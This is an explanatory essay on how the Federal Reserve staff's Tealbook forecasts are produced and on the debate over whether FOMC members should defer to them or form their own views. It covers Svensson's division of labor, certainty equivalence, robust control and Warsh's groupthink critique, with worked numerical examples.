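# Central bank staff forecasts and policymakers' dependence on them

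## How a staff forecast is made and reaches the committee

Central banks set interest rates through committees, and those committees work from economic forecasts that a permanent expert staff writes for them. The members have the legal authority to decide, but few of them could produce a forecast in that detail on their own. Since at least the 1990s economists have disagreed about how far members should simply accept the staff's numbers. Much of the best evidence comes from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because it keeps its staff's forecast apart from its policymakers' own forecasts and eventually publishes both. Researchers can go back and check who came closer. (For many years the staff also came closer than private forecasters, which is a large part of why anyone thought deference might be wise.)

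At the Federal Reserve, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets a target for the federal funds rate, the rate banks charge each other for overnight loans of their balances at the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve's *About the FOMC* explains that a change in that rate moves other short-term rates, then long-term rates, the exchange rate and credit, and eventually employment and prices. These effects often take a year or more, so when members choose a rate, they need some idea of what the economy will be like by then.

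The FOMC has twelve voting members: the seven governors of the Federal Reserve Board in Washington, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and four of the other eleven regional Reserve Bank presidents, who take one-year turns. The Board's chair also chairs the FOMC. According to the Federal Reserve's *What is the FOMC and when does it meet?*, the presidents without a vote still attend every meeting, join the discussion and help assess the economy and the policy options. With every position filled, nineteen people take part. The committee meets eight times a year, and the economist Gerlach (2026) points out in *Fewer Fed Meetings, More Consequential Decisions?* that US law requires only four meetings.

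### Making the forecast

Before each meeting, economists on the Federal Reserve Board's staff write a confidential forecast of the US economy. The document was called the Greenbook, after its green cover, until 2010 and has been called the Tealbook since. It forecasts output and its components, several measures of inflation, unemployment and many other variables, quarter by quarter.

The staff start by estimating the current state of the economy. The first official estimate of a quarter's output arrives about a month after the quarter ends, and statisticians then revise it, so the staff estimate the current quarter from the data already available, such as payrolls, retail sales and price indexes. They continue to update their numbers between one Tealbook and the next as new data come out, as shown in a set of internal forecasts that Chang and Levinson used.

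In *Economic Modeling* (1997), Laurence Meyer, then a Federal Reserve governor, called the staff forecast for the quarters ahead "fundamentally judgmental". A team of specialists produces it, rather than a large computer model, and each specialist covers a sector of the economy. The specialists consult equations that describe their sectors, and sometimes purely statistical models, but can depart from the results. They start from a constraint on total income, then revise one another's forecasts in rounds until the sectors fit together.

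The staff's equation for inflation gives an idea of what such a specialist consults. Peneva, Rudd and Villar (2025), in *Retrospective on the Federal Reserve Board Staff's Inflation Forecast Errors since 2019*, three of the Board's own economists, set out the version in use on the eve of the pandemic. It is a Phillips curve, a relation between inflation and slack in the economy. In words:

*core inflation = α × last period's core inflation + (1 − α) × trend inflation + β × slack + supply shocks + an unexplained remainder*

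Core inflation leaves out food and energy prices. Slack is roughly the gap between the unemployment rate and the rate that would keep inflation steady. The number α, between zero and one, determines how long a shock lingers, and β determines how strongly a tight or slack labor market moves prices. The staff thought β was small and the trend stable. Nobody can observe the trend or the unemployment rate that would keep inflation steady, so the staff have to estimate both. They also knew they did not fully understand why the trend had become so stable.

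Alongside equations for single sectors, the Board maintains FRB/US, a model of the whole US economy that its economists began using in 1996. They can change one assumption in the model, such as the price of oil, and trace the effects on spending, hiring and prices. Specialists still produce the baseline forecast using their judgment, and the staff use FRB/US to check it and work out variations on it.

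Peneva and colleagues describe how the staff used judgment in April 2021, after the March reading for core prices came in higher than the staff had expected. Part of the surprise came from an enormous jump in charges on checking accounts and other bank services. Prices for hotel rooms, car rentals, furniture and large appliances had also risen notably. The staff decided that the bank charges carried no information about future inflation and ignored them, but they raised their projection for the next few months "by a touch" in response to the other increases. A model can be set to ignore a price increase or respond to it, but someone has to decide which. The next three months of data came in far above what the staff expected.

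### The conditioning path and the alternatives

The staff cannot forecast inflation without assuming something about interest rates, which the committee is about to decide. They therefore fix a future course for the federal funds rate, called the conditioning path, before they build the rest of the forecast. Guisinger, McCracken and Owyang (2023) report in *Reconsidering the Fed's Inflation Forecasting Advantage* that this path runs between four and ten quarters ahead.

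A staff forecast projects what will happen if the interest rate follows an assumed path. Suppose the staff assume a rate of 4 percent through next year and project inflation of 2.5 percent. The committee then raises the rate to 5 percent, and inflation comes out at 2.2 percent. The staff missed by 0.3 points, but they may still have understood the economy well. Private forecasters aren't given a path, so they must also predict what the committee will do. When the staff's forecasts are more accurate than private ones, the forecasts alone don't show whether the staff understood the economy better or had a better idea of what the committee would do.

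Besides interest rates, Meyer lists fiscal policy, oil prices and foreign economic policies among the assumptions. In BloombergQuint's *Meet the Woman Leading the Fed's Crucial Economic Forecasting Team*, the head of the team described always having to write down an assumption about where fiscal policy would end up, which depends on what Congress does next.

This process produces one central projection, the baseline, which describes the course the staff think most likely. The Tealbook also contains alternative scenarios, in which the staff change an assumption or add a shock and project a different course for the economy. These scenarios help officials prepare for an economy that takes an unexpected turn, as Marketplace's *The Fed's Tealbook ponders alternate economic scenarios* (2025) explained after Jay Powell, then the Fed chair, mentioned them at a press conference. The Board economists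 Herbst, Konzem and Scofield observe that central banks often emphasize a single baseline in their internal deliberations, even though monetary policy is ultimately about managing risks. A committee member who absorbs only the baseline learns rather little about what could go badly wrong.

### From the Tealbook to the vote

Members receive the forecast about a week before the meeting and read it in advance. The meeting usually takes two days. The staff first present their forecast and, if members have prepared their own for that meeting, summarize those too. Each participant then gives a view of the economy in turn, in what is called the "go-around". Reserve Bank presidents often report what businesses in their districts have told them.

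The committee next turns to policy. In a second part of the Tealbook, the staff have written alternative drafts of the statement the FOMC will publish, some easier on inflation and some tougher. Participants say which draft they prefer and why, the chair makes a proposal, and the twelve voting members vote on it.

Kevin Warsh, chair of the Federal Reserve since the spring of 2026, announced in the *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026) that one of the eight meetings in 2027 would deal only with long-run strategy, with no vote on rates expected. He said two meetings in 2028 would probably do the same.

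The go-around takes up a good part of each meeting. Romer and Romer (2008), in *The FOMC versus the Staff*, pointed out that members use it to give their own views of where the economy is heading. Even when members turn to policy, they talk more about what a rate change would do than about which result would be best for the country. They evidently do not regard the staff forecast as having settled the matter.

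### The members' own forecasts

From July 1979, each member also submitted forecasts of inflation, unemployment and growth twice a year, in February and July, for a report that the Federal Reserve had to send to Congress. The report gave the full range of forecasts and usually a "central tendency", the range left after dropping the extremes, typically the three highest and three lowest. Researchers who want a single "FOMC forecast" from those years generally use the midpoint of the central tendency.

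In late 2007 the committee replaced this with the Summary of Economic Projections (SEP), which it publishes four times a year. Since 2012 the SEP has included the "dot plot", a chart with one anonymous dot for each participant's view of where the federal funds rate should go.

People often confuse the SEP with the staff forecast. Brookings' *The Fed staff forecast vs. the median FOMC forecast* notes that the median of the members' projections often passes for "the Fed forecast", although the staff make a separate one that the public generally cannot see for five years. The staff work as a team to produce one consistent account of the economy, based on one assumed path for interest rates. In the SEP, each participant assumes whatever interest rates he or she thinks appropriate. The median for inflation may come from one person and the median for unemployment from another, so quite possibly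 no participant believes the combination.

The June 2026 edition of the SEP shows how widely the underlying assumptions can differ. Saphir (2026), in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review*, reported that nine participants expected to raise rates by the end of the year, eight expected to hold them and one saw a need for a cut. The median projection for year-end inflation was 3.6 percent, but readers could not tell which inflation forecast went with which dot. Policymakers concede this defect. Warsh, a longtime critic of the exercise, was the only one of the nineteen participants who declined to submit a rate path. He also set up a task force to review the Fed's communications, including the SEP. The Federal Reserve (2026) still published projections with the September meeting.

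Comparisons of members' forecasts with the staff's need to account for timing. In the period that Romer and Romer studied, members had the staff forecast when they wrote their own. Members could also revise their forecasts for about a week after the meeting, when they had heard everyone else and perhaps seen new data, but the staff could not revise theirs.

### Five years of waiting

By rule, the staff projections become public after five years, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Tealbook (formerly Greenbook) Data Sets*. The Philadelphia Fed, one of the twelve Reserve Banks, then posts them for researchers, along with the interest rates and other financial assumptions behind them.

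The delay helps researchers in only one way. Private forecasters cannot copy a document they cannot see, so comparing them with the staff is fairly clean. Otherwise the delay is a hindrance, because it keeps recent forecasts out of most studies. Romer and Romer, writing in January 2008, had to stop at 2001, and Guisinger and colleagues, in a paper they revised in October 2023, stopped at 2016. Anyone who wants to know whether the staff forecast well today has to extrapolate from their record at least five years ago, under different conditions and with partly different people. The main exception so far is the paper by Peneva and colleagues, who work for the Board and published the course of the staff's inflation projections from 2020 to 2024 well ahead of schedule. The early release is welcome, but it is the staff's account of their own mistakes.

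The samples are also small. Before 2007, members made forecasts only twice a year. For each variable, they made one forecast in February and two in July, one for the current year and one for the next. This gives at most 68 observations per variable from July 1979 to July 2001. Many of these cover overlapping periods, so a single unexpected recession can cause errors in several forecasts at once.

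### Measuring who was right

The forecast error is the actual outcome minus the forecast. If the staff project 2 percent inflation and it turns out to be 3 percent, the error is +1 percentage point. Researchers have to choose which figure to treat as the actual outcome, because statisticians keep revising the data for output and prices. Romer and Romer used the estimates available about three months after the quarter in question, reasoning that forecasters were probably trying to predict something close to those.

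A simple average of forecast errors helps detect bias, a tendency to forecast too high or too low, but it measures accuracy poorly because positive and negative errors cancel. Researchers therefore use the mean squared error, the average of the squared errors, which is lower for more accurate forecasts. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so one miss of two points counts as much as four misses of one point.

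Mean squared error ranks two forecasts. It does not tell a person who already has the better one whether to bother reading the other, and for a committee with a staff forecast on the table this is the more useful thing to know. One forecast encompasses another when, once you know the first, the second adds no predictive power. The usual test is a regression, a statistical procedure that finds the weights with which the forecasts would best have predicted what happened:

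*outcome = a + b × staff forecast + c × other forecast*

The constant *a* corrects for bias. If *b* is estimated at one and *c* at zero, the staff forecast encompasses the other. If *c* is clearly above zero, the other forecast contains information that the staff missed.

This invented example has four years of inflation forecasts, in percent. The last two columns give two possible sets of outcomes for the same forecasts.

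| Year | Staff forecast | Committee forecast | Outcome if the committee adds nothing | Outcome if the committee adds something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.4 |

The committee's forecast is a point below the staff's in years 1 and 3 and a point above it in years 2 and 4. In the "adds nothing" column, inflation is half a point above the staff forecast in one of the two years when the committee's forecast is lower, and half a point below it in the other. The same is true of the two years when the committee's forecast is higher. Knowing which way the committee differed from the staff would therefore not have helped anyone predict inflation better than the staff did, and the regression gives *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0. The mean squared error is 0.25 for the staff and 1.25 for the committee.

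In the "adds something" column, inflation always fell between the two forecasts, closer to the staff's than to the committee's. The regression now gives *b* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.4, and in this artificial example, combining the forecasts with those weights predicts inflation exactly every year. In year 1, for instance, 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. The committee's forecasts are still less accurate than the staff's, with a mean squared error of 0.36 against 0.16. A less accurate forecast can be well worth having if its author knows something the other forecaster does not.

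In real data, a *c* near zero can have more than one explanation. If members had copied the staff almost exactly, the two forecasts would move together and the regression could not separate their weights. Romer and Romer had much of this problem with growth forecasts. With so few observations, an estimate of zero may also have a margin of error too wide to rule out a useful contribution.

The order of the forecasts also matters, because committee members had read the staff forecast before writing their own. If they had made the best use of it, their forecasts would already have contained everything of value in it, and the weights would have been zero on the staff and one on the committee. A gap in expertise between the staff and the members is therefore not enough to explain why the weights were instead one on the staff and zero on the committee.

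## The case for taking the staff forecast as given

If members' forecasts add nothing to the staff's, members could stop making them and use the staff's instead. The Swedish economist Lars Svensson argued for this before Romer and Romer tested the FOMC, proposing a division of labor between forecasters and decision-makers.

### The staff list outcomes and the committee chooses

*Inflation Targeting as a Monetary Policy Rule* (Svensson 1998, published 1999) describes a procedure for setting interest rates at central banks that announce an inflation target, such as 2 percent. The staff forecast inflation and the output gap, which is the difference between what the economy produces and what it can sustainably produce, under several possible interest rate paths. The committee picks the forecasts that "look best", meaning that inflation returns to the target and the output gap closes at an appropriate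 pace. It then sets today's interest rate according to the path behind those forecasts. The staff and committee repeat the process at the next meeting with new information.

This leaves members with a real decision, because bringing inflation down faster usually reduces output. How much output to give up is a value judgment that no forecast can settle. Svensson (1999), in *Price Stability as a Target for Monetary Policy*, thought members could do much of this by comparing charts of the alternatives. He remarked that households and firms solve harder problems of this kind, usually without a large staff of economics PhDs. He opposed binding the committee to a fixed formula for the interest rate. A formula cannot take account of information that its designers left out, and a computer could apply it without a committee.

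Svensson also wanted the forecast to constrain members' judgment. Suppose a member hears from several businesses that they are about to raise prices. Under his procedure, this news can justify raising the interest rate only if someone shows that it changes the forecast for inflation or output at a horizon that policy can still affect. Without this step, he argued, extra information and hunches make policy arbitrary and open to abuse.

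Romer and Romer drew a stricter rule from Svensson's division of labor. They suggested that the staff present the options with a forecast for each, and that the FOMC choose among them without debating the likely outcomes. Svensson was less definite about who should have the final say on the forecast. In a footnote to his 1999 paper, he reported the view of Mervyn King of the Bank of England that the committee should have it, after some exchanges with the staff.

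The Romers' case for taking the staff forecast as given rested on comparative advantage. In *Christina and David Romer* (2008), an interview in the Minneapolis Fed's magazine, The Region, they pointed out that the Federal Reserve has hundreds of PhD economists and that no FOMC member puts comparable resources into forecasting. Their test had found little of value in the members' forecasts. They conceded in their paper that theory alone cannot settle who should forecast, because the answer depends on the relative skill of staff and members and may vary across times and places.

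They also remarked that policymakers in many other countries are less likely to be experts than FOMC members, and so even less likely to have something to add to the staff forecast. This is plausible, but they tested only the United States and asked for tests elsewhere. A country with a less expert committee may also have a weaker staff, and the case for deference depends on the gap in expertise between the two.

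### When the mean forecast is enough

A member might object that a single forecast hides the uncertainty that a committee exists to deal with. The best answer is a mathematical result called certainty equivalence. According to *Monetary policy and uncertainty*, a Bank of England article, the economist Henri Theil showed in 1958 that under certain conditions policymakers do best to ignore uncertainty altogether. Before Svensson applied this result to central banks, Kareken and Miller had urged the FOMC, in *The Policy Procedure of the FOMC*, to replace its way of working with one they named after Theil.

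The result starts from a loss function, a formula for how bad each outcome is. The usual choice for inflation is the squared distance from the target. Write inflation as the mean forecast, *m*, plus a surprise, *e*, that averages zero. With a target of *T*, the loss is:

*(m + e − T)² = (m − T)² + 2(m − T)e + e²*

Now average over all the possible surprises. The middle term disappears because *e* averages zero, and the average of *e²* is the variance, a measure of how widely outcomes spread around the mean. This leaves:

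*expected loss = (mean forecast − target)² + variance*

If the interest rate has no effect on the variance, the second term is the same for every option and cannot change which one is best. The committee then needs only the mean forecast for each option.

Suppose the inflation target is 2 percent and the committee can hold its interest rate at 4 percent or raise it to 5 percent. The staff's mean forecast for inflation is 2.5 percent if the committee holds the rate and 2.2 percent if it raises the rate. In either case, inflation is equally likely to be one percentage point above or below the forecast.

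| | Hold at 4 percent | Raise to 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Possible inflation outcomes | 1.5 or 3.5 | 1.2 or 3.2 |
| Loss from each outcome | 0.25 or 2.25 | 0.64 or 1.44 |
| Expected loss | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| Squared gap between mean forecast and target | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Variance | 1 | 1 |

Raising the rate is better by 0.21, which is also the difference between the squared gaps. A member who saw only the two mean forecasts would make the same choice, by the same margin, as one who studied every possible outcome.

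Members who accept the same forecasts can still vote differently, because Svensson's loss function also includes the squared output gap, multiplied by a weight for how much the committee cares about output relative to inflation. Suppose raising the rate would leave output 0.6 percent below what the economy can sustain, while holding would leave no gap. The variances still cancel, so they can be left out. Holding then gives a loss of 0.25, and raising gives a loss of 0.04 plus 0.36 times the weight on output. A member whose weight is one half gets a loss of 0.22 from raising and votes to raise, while a member whose weight is one gets 0.40 and votes to hold. They disagree only about how much output matters, and Svensson's division leaves that kind of disagreement to the committee.

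The staff also have to estimate where the economy is now, and Svensson and Woodford (1999), in *Indicator Variables for Optimal Policy*, showed that this too can be separate from the members' values. In their model, a central bank has to infer the economy's sustainable output from noisy data. The best weight on each piece of data depends on how noisy it is and how the economy works, not on how much the committee cares about inflation relative to output. Members who disagree about whether inflation or unemployment matters more should therefore want the same estimate. They should also act on that estimate as if it were certain, because the staff have already given the noisy data less weight, and a member who plays down the estimated output gap for being uncertain would be discounting it a second time.

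Svensson and Woodford's separation of estimates from values requires the central bank and the private sector to have the same information. The staff have better information than outsiders, which is one of the main reasons for deferring to them, but this advantage violates that condition.

### What the result takes for granted

Policy can change the variance. In the example, suppose nobody is sure how strongly a rate increase works, so that after an increase inflation could end up 1.2 points above or below the forecast instead of one. The variance is now 1.44 and the expected loss from raising is 1.48, against 1.25 for holding. Holding is now the better choice, although its mean forecast is further from the target. Svensson acknowledged this problem, citing William Brainard's finding that policymakers should usually move more cautiously when they are uncertain about the effects of policy.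 A similar problem arises when the economy responds unevenly, for instance because interest rates cannot fall far below zero.

His remedy was to have the staff show the committee a probability distribution for each interest rate path. That would keep the division of labor and give up only the convenience of a single number. He did not know whether it would change many decisions.

Even when certainty equivalence holds, the staff need to report the mean forecast, but the Tealbook's baseline is the most likely outcome. The two differ when the risks are lopsided. If inflation has an 80 percent chance of being 2 percent and a 20 percent chance of being 4.5 percent, the most likely outcome is on target and the mean is half a point above it. Svensson noted that the Bank of England and the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, both published the most likely outcome as their central forecast. Strictly,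 the most likely outcome suits only a committee that regards every miss as equally bad, however small, and Svensson called such preferences "relatively bizarre". If the committee's loss grows in proportion to the miss, the right number is the median. The staff therefore need some idea of the committee's preferences to choose which forecast to report.

Squaring the miss also makes inflation one point too high exactly as bad as inflation one point too low. In *The Asymmetric Federal Reserve Objective*, Kocherlakota (2023) used the SEP to argue that the Federal Reserve treats overshoots as worse than undershoots. A committee with such preferences needs to know how likely an overshoot is, which it cannot learn from the mean.

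The asymmetry may already be built into the forecast. Capistrán (2008), in *Bias in Federal Reserve inflation forecasts*, found that the Federal Reserve's forecasts tended to be too low from late 1968 until Paul Volcker became chair in 1979, and too high from then until 1998. He calculated that such forecasts would be rational if the Fed had a greater dislike of inflation below target before Volcker and of inflation above target afterwards. If he is right, members who took these forecasts as neutral facts were also accepting somebody's judgment about which mistake was worse. The evidence is indirect, though, because forecasters who were slow to notice inflation rising in the 1970s and falling in the 1980s would have made much the same errors.

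Svensson's calculation also assumes that everyone knows how the economy works and agrees about it. But he cited reports that FOMC members had different models of the economy as well as different objectives. Such disagreements are easier to see at the Riksbank, which published minutes and, according to Woodford's *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy*, uses a procedure like Svensson's. A new six-member board took over the Riksbank's interest rate decisions in January 1999.

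In *Conducting Monetary Policy with a Collegial Board*, Berg and Lindberg (2000) reviewed the board's first year. Members never disagreed about how quickly to return inflation to the target, the question Svensson's division leaves to them. They disagreed mostly about the forecast. Eva Srejber rejected the majority's view that deregulation and competition had weakened the link between growth and inflation. She also expected oil at around $20 a barrel, while the majority assumed just over $17. Villy Bergström voted against a rate increase because he thought the wage forecast was too high. The board could have the staff's forecast revised, and when members disagreed, the published version followed the majority.

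A supporter of deference can argue that the Riksbank's board members should not have spent their time debating the forecast. That may be right, and the minutes do not show whose forecasts were better. But the board had a clear target and its members disagreed little about goals, so they would have had very little left to discuss if they had taken the forecast as given.

Finally, members have to trust the staff to be competent and to report what they believe. Even honest forecasts may be biased. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) examines a forecaster who wants only to be accurate but knows that the decision-maker will act on the forecast and change the outcome. The forecast can allow for this reaction and remain unbiased if the forecaster can predict it exactly, but when the reaction is uncertain, the most accurate forecast is generally biased. Asking the staff for a separate forecast under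 each interest rate path ought to reduce this problem, since each forecast takes the committee's action as fixed. But it also makes the staff harder to check, because the committee follows only one path and nobody learns what would have happened under the others.

### Authority over goals and authority over facts

Deference also has a democratic argument behind it, which does not depend on certainty equivalence. In The Region, Christina Romer gave the example of a supply shock, such as a jump in oil prices, that forces a central bank to accept either higher inflation or lower output. Economics has no objectively right answer to that choice, she said, so people whom the democratic process has appointed and confirmed should make it. David Romer added that this is clearly not something to delegate to the staff. (Their description fits the Federal Reserve's governors, whom the president nominates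 and the Senate confirms, better than the Reserve Bank presidents, whom their banks' directors choose with the Board's approval.)

Appointment to a central bank's policy committee gives a member the right to decide how much unemployment is worth accepting to bring inflation down, but it does not make the member's estimate of that unemployment more accurate. If members can adjust the forecast, one who wants low rates can forecast low inflation and never have to defend the preference. If they must take the staff forecast as given, they have to justify their votes by what they value, and the public can judge them on those values.

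The usual reply is that facts and goals are hard to separate under uncertainty. The staff cannot show the committee every possible interest rate path, so they choose a few, and members cannot vote for a path they have not seen. The staff also decide which risks deserve an alternative scenario and how much evidence should change the baseline. If they see a one-in-ten chance that inflation is about to rise sharply, whether they build a scenario around it depends partly on how bad it would be to miss it, which is a judgment about goals. Members can ask for a missing path or scenario, but only if they know enough about the economy to notice that it is missing.

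## The case for policymakers forming their own view

A member needs some view of the economy that did not come from the staff in order to notice that a scenario is missing. Others have given stronger reasons for members to think for themselves. One argument is that members forecast worse than the staff but that this does not matter.

### Planning for a worse case

In *A Defense of the FOMC* (2012), the economists Martin Ellison and Thomas Sargent responded to the Romers. They proposed that committee members doubted the staff's model, worked out how badly things could go if it was wrong, and published that worse case as their forecast. If so, the Romers tested the accuracy of forecasts that members had not intended as predictions.

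The worst-case forecast comes from robust control, a method for making decisions with a model that may be wrong. The committee starts with the staff's model, which it considers the best available, and then considers other models that are not too different. For each interest rate it could set, it works out which of these models, if true, would lead to the most harm. It then chooses the rate for which this greatest harm is smallest. The worst-case forecast is what would happen at that rate if the most harmful model were true.

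Suppose the staff think inflation is heading for 3 percent, against a target of 2 percent. Each percentage point the committee adds to its interest rate lowers inflation by half a point and pushes output half a percent below what the economy can sustain. The committee's loss is the squared gap between inflation and its target plus the squared output gap. The committee suspects that the staff have underestimated how long inflation lasts, in which case inflation is heading for 4 percent, but the committee cannot say how likely that is.

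| | Raise by 1 point | Raise by 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation if the staff are right | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Inflation if the staff are wrong | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Loss if the staff are right | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Loss if the staff are wrong | 2.5 | 2.0 |

A committee that trusts the staff raises the rate by 1 point, while a robust committee raises it by 2 to limit its worst possible loss to 2.0 instead of 2.5. The robust committee publishes a forecast of 3 percent inflation. If the staff are right, inflation comes out at 2 percent, as their model predicts for that interest rate, and the committee's forecast is 1 point too high. If this happens at every meeting, the committee's mean squared error is 1 and the staff's is zero. The committee's forecast is also always the staff's plus one, so it adds no information. The committee fails both of the Romers' tests, even though it achieved its aim of limiting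 its worst loss.

When the staff are right, however, the robust committee's loss is twice what it could have been. With these numbers, raising by 2 points beats raising by 1 on average only if the staff are more likely to be wrong than right. A committee that saw a one-in-five chance of the staff being wrong would do best to raise by 1.2 points. Robust control is for committees that cannot estimate that chance, or that will accept a considerably higher average loss to avoid the worst outcome.

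Donald Kohn, a Federal Reserve governor from 2002 to 2010, described a real decision in similar terms. In 2003 the FOMC cut its rate to an unusually low level and kept it there for a long time, partly because it feared that falling inflation could leave the economy persistently weak with interest rates stuck at zero. Kohn called this insurance against "a bad but improbable event" and said it resembled robust control.

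The working-paper version, *A defence of the FOMC* (Ellison and Sargent, 2009), sets out a model in which the committee has to use noisy data to estimate the unemployment rate that keeps inflation steady, which drifts over time. To find the worst case, the committee imagines an opponent who can distort both how the economy moves from one period to the next and the committee's estimate of the economy's current state. The opponent incurs a penalty for each distortion, and the penalty is smaller the more the committee doubts the model.

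Ellison and Sargent simulated 68 periods, about as many observations as the Romers had, with forecasts four periods ahead. The mean squared error for inflation was 3.36 for the simulated staff and 4.26 for the simulated committee, and for unemployment it was 2.80 and 3.34, respectively. The regression put a weight of 1.22 on the staff's inflation forecast and −0.16 on the committee's, much like the Romers' result. The Romers also found that policy tended to be unexpectedly tight when members forecast more inflation than the staff did. The same happens in the simulation, because the committee responds to the worst case.

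### How much the theory can excuse

The staff were bound to forecast better in this simulation because their model was the true one. The simulation shows that a sensible committee could have produced the Romers' results, but so could a committee of poor forecasters who trusted their hunches. Ellison and Sargent concede that it is open to debate whether people at the Federal Reserve see their own work this way.

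Members' unemployment forecasts don't obviously fit the theory. On average, members forecast inflation 0.13 points above the staff, as people planning for the worst might, but unemployment 0.06 points below, which looks like optimism. Ellison and Sargent reply that in their model, high inflation combined with low unemployment signals persistent trouble ahead. The worst-case unemployment forecast can be above or below the staff's, depending on the strength of the committee's two doubts. Because Ellison and Sargent chose those two strengths to match the two average gaps, the model's good fit is weak evidence for the theory.

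The model fits only if the committee worries about where the economy is now and hardly at all about how it will move from there. James Bullard, then president of the St. Louis Fed, had said that most policy discussion concerned the current state of the economy, which gives the theory a little support from outside the model.

Treating policymakers' forecasts as worst cases could still excuse almost any bad forecast. In 2021, FOMC members expected inflation to fade quickly, which is hardly the worst case for a committee worried about high inflation. But according to *An Early Retrospective on Monetary Policy in the Powell Era* (Romer and Romer, 2026), the FOMC also feared that inflation would fall back below its target, so a defender could call the low forecasts a worst case too.

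To rule this out, members would have to name the danger before the outcome is known and publish the worst case next to what they actually expect. The theory would then lose support if the gap between the two did not widen when members had more doubts about the model, or if interest rates did not respond to the gap. The FOMC did part of this in 2003, when it said that a further fall in inflation would be unwelcome.

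Transcripts offer another check because members have to voice their worries before they vote. In *Policymakers' Uncertainty*, Cieslak, Hansen and colleagues (2023) used software to measure how much uncertainty FOMC members expressed between 1987 and 2015. When members sounded more uncertain about inflation while discussing the economy, they were more hawkish on policy later in the meeting, even after controlling for the staff forecast. A one-standard-deviation increase in this uncertainty was associated with a federal funds rate 0.31 percentage points higher eight meetings later. The effect came entirely from the members' uncertainty, not the staff's.

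Policymakers seem to act on dangers that the staff's central forecast leaves out, but their worries did not predict higher inflation. Tighter policy may have prevented it, or they may have worried too much. Cieslak and colleagues, unlike Ellison and Sargent, attribute the pattern to policymakers' fear of losing their credibility on inflation, which they could have felt even while trusting the staff's model completely.

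A simpler theory of caution, that FOMC members shade their forecasts because they regard some misses as worse than others, explains the forecasts less well. In *Using forecasts to uncover the loss function of FOMC members*, Pierdzioch, Rülke and Tillmann found that members minded more about forecasting inflation and unemployment too low than too high, but that the forecasts were still biased after allowing for this. Since Capistrán had found similar preferences behind the staff's forecasts, they concluded that preferences probably did not explain why one group predicted better. Ellison and Sargent's explanation could still hold, because doubting a model is different from disliking a particular error, but the finding makes it harder to excuse the members' forecasts as deliberate shading.

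A committee can be too cautious even when some caution is justified. Tetlow and von zur Muehlen (2003), working at the Federal Reserve Board, compared several robust policies in a model of the inflation of the 1970s. The robust approach helped only when they tailored it carefully to the problem, and the version with the fewest assumptions about what might be wrong with the model went too far. In Ellison and Sargent's own model, a committee with too many doubts finds no policy tolerable because the opponent it imagines becomes too powerful. Control theorists call this "neurotic breakdown."

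In Ellison and Sargent's model of the FOMC, the staff forecast is still the best prediction, and the committee builds its worst case by distorting it. If they are right, members need to judge how far to trust the staff's model, and they could ask the staff to work out the consequences. This is a much narrower kind of independence than writing a rival forecast. It goes beyond Svensson's remedy of having the staff show a range of outcomes, because a range calculated from a faulty model may be faulty too.

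### One model, one error

Ellison and Sargent describe a committee that distrusts the staff's model, but Kevin Warsh, a Federal Reserve governor from 2006 to 2011, thought the real committee did not distrust it enough. In *Challenging the Groupthink of the Guild*, a speech to business economists, Warsh (2016) said that committee participants' estimates of growth and unemployment were usually close together and closely matched the staff forecast. He saw this as groupthink and feared that it spread to outside economists, Wall Street and business leaders.

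Clustering might matter because participants who all start from the staff's numbers share any mistakes in them, and averaging doesn't remove shared errors. Suppose nineteen participants make unbiased forecasts, each with a mean squared error of 1. If their errors are uncorrelated, most of them cancel, and the average of the nineteen forecasts has a mean squared error of about 0.05. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the figure is about 0.91, only slightly better than one participant's forecast.

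Warsh recalled putting his criticism of the models to Ben Bernanke when both were in public service. Bernanke seemed sympathetic but answered that "it takes a model to beat a model". This objection is serious because a member who says the staff forecast is wrong has not yet said what inflation will be, and the committee still has to set a rate. Warsh replied that policymakers could not wait for a new generation of PhD students to produce better models, and that in the meantime they should admit large margins of error, pay more attention to financial markets and stop trying to fine-tune the economy.

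Warsh was right that doubt can change policy without a rival forecast, and robust control relies on the same idea. But doubt alone does not determine which direction policy should move. Warsh wanted policymakers to respond only to large, persistent changes in the economy, while the committee using robust control in the example above responded more strongly than the staff's model implied it should.

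In *Institutional Design*, Warsh (2016) looked for the cause of conformity on policy committees in the way they meet. He borrowed a distinction from management research between inquiry, in which people share information and test each other's assumptions, and advocacy, in which they defend positions they already hold. He had listened to meetings of the Bank of England's nine-member Monetary Policy Committee for an official review. On the first day members questioned one another and played devil's advocate, but on the second they mostly explained their votes, often from prepared texts.

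To Warsh, the FOMC seemed to do less of the first. About sixty people attended its meetings, compared with about fifteen at the Bank of England. FOMC members rarely voted against the chair, whereas about half of the British meetings had produced at least one vote against the majority, and the governor had been outvoted nine times since 1997. The Reserve Bank presidents had their own economists, but Warsh observed that these economists' models were much like the Board's. In the discussion printed with the paper, he suggested borrowing from national security the practice of setting a "red team" against a "blue team".

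Charles Plosser, a former president of the Philadelphia Fed, disagreed with part of this. He said that FOMC debates ran over many meetings, so a prepared statement might answer something a colleague had said months before. Someone who judged the committee by one meeting would miss the exchange.

Close agreement between policymakers and staff is weak evidence of groupthink by itself. In *The calculus of dissent* (2022), Thomas Hogan studied the FOMC's growth projections from 1992 to 2016. Summarizing the results in The Daily Economy's *The Fed Has a Groupthink Problem. Warsh Can Fix It*, he wrote that members mostly stayed close to the staff and that diversity of thought made their projections more accurate. Hogan blames groupthink, but he acknowledges that members might follow the staff because they recognize the staff's forecasts as the best, which would produce the same agreement as timidity.

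Looking at people who never saw the staff forecast can help test whether conformity inside the Fed caused FOMC members' errors. If these people avoided the same errors, conformity is a plausible cause. But Warsh himself said in his speech that the Fed, the White House and the consensus of private forecasters had all failed to accurately forecast a single recession a year ahead since the Second World War. He could answer that the Fed's groupthink had spread to the others, but recessions may simply be hard to predict.

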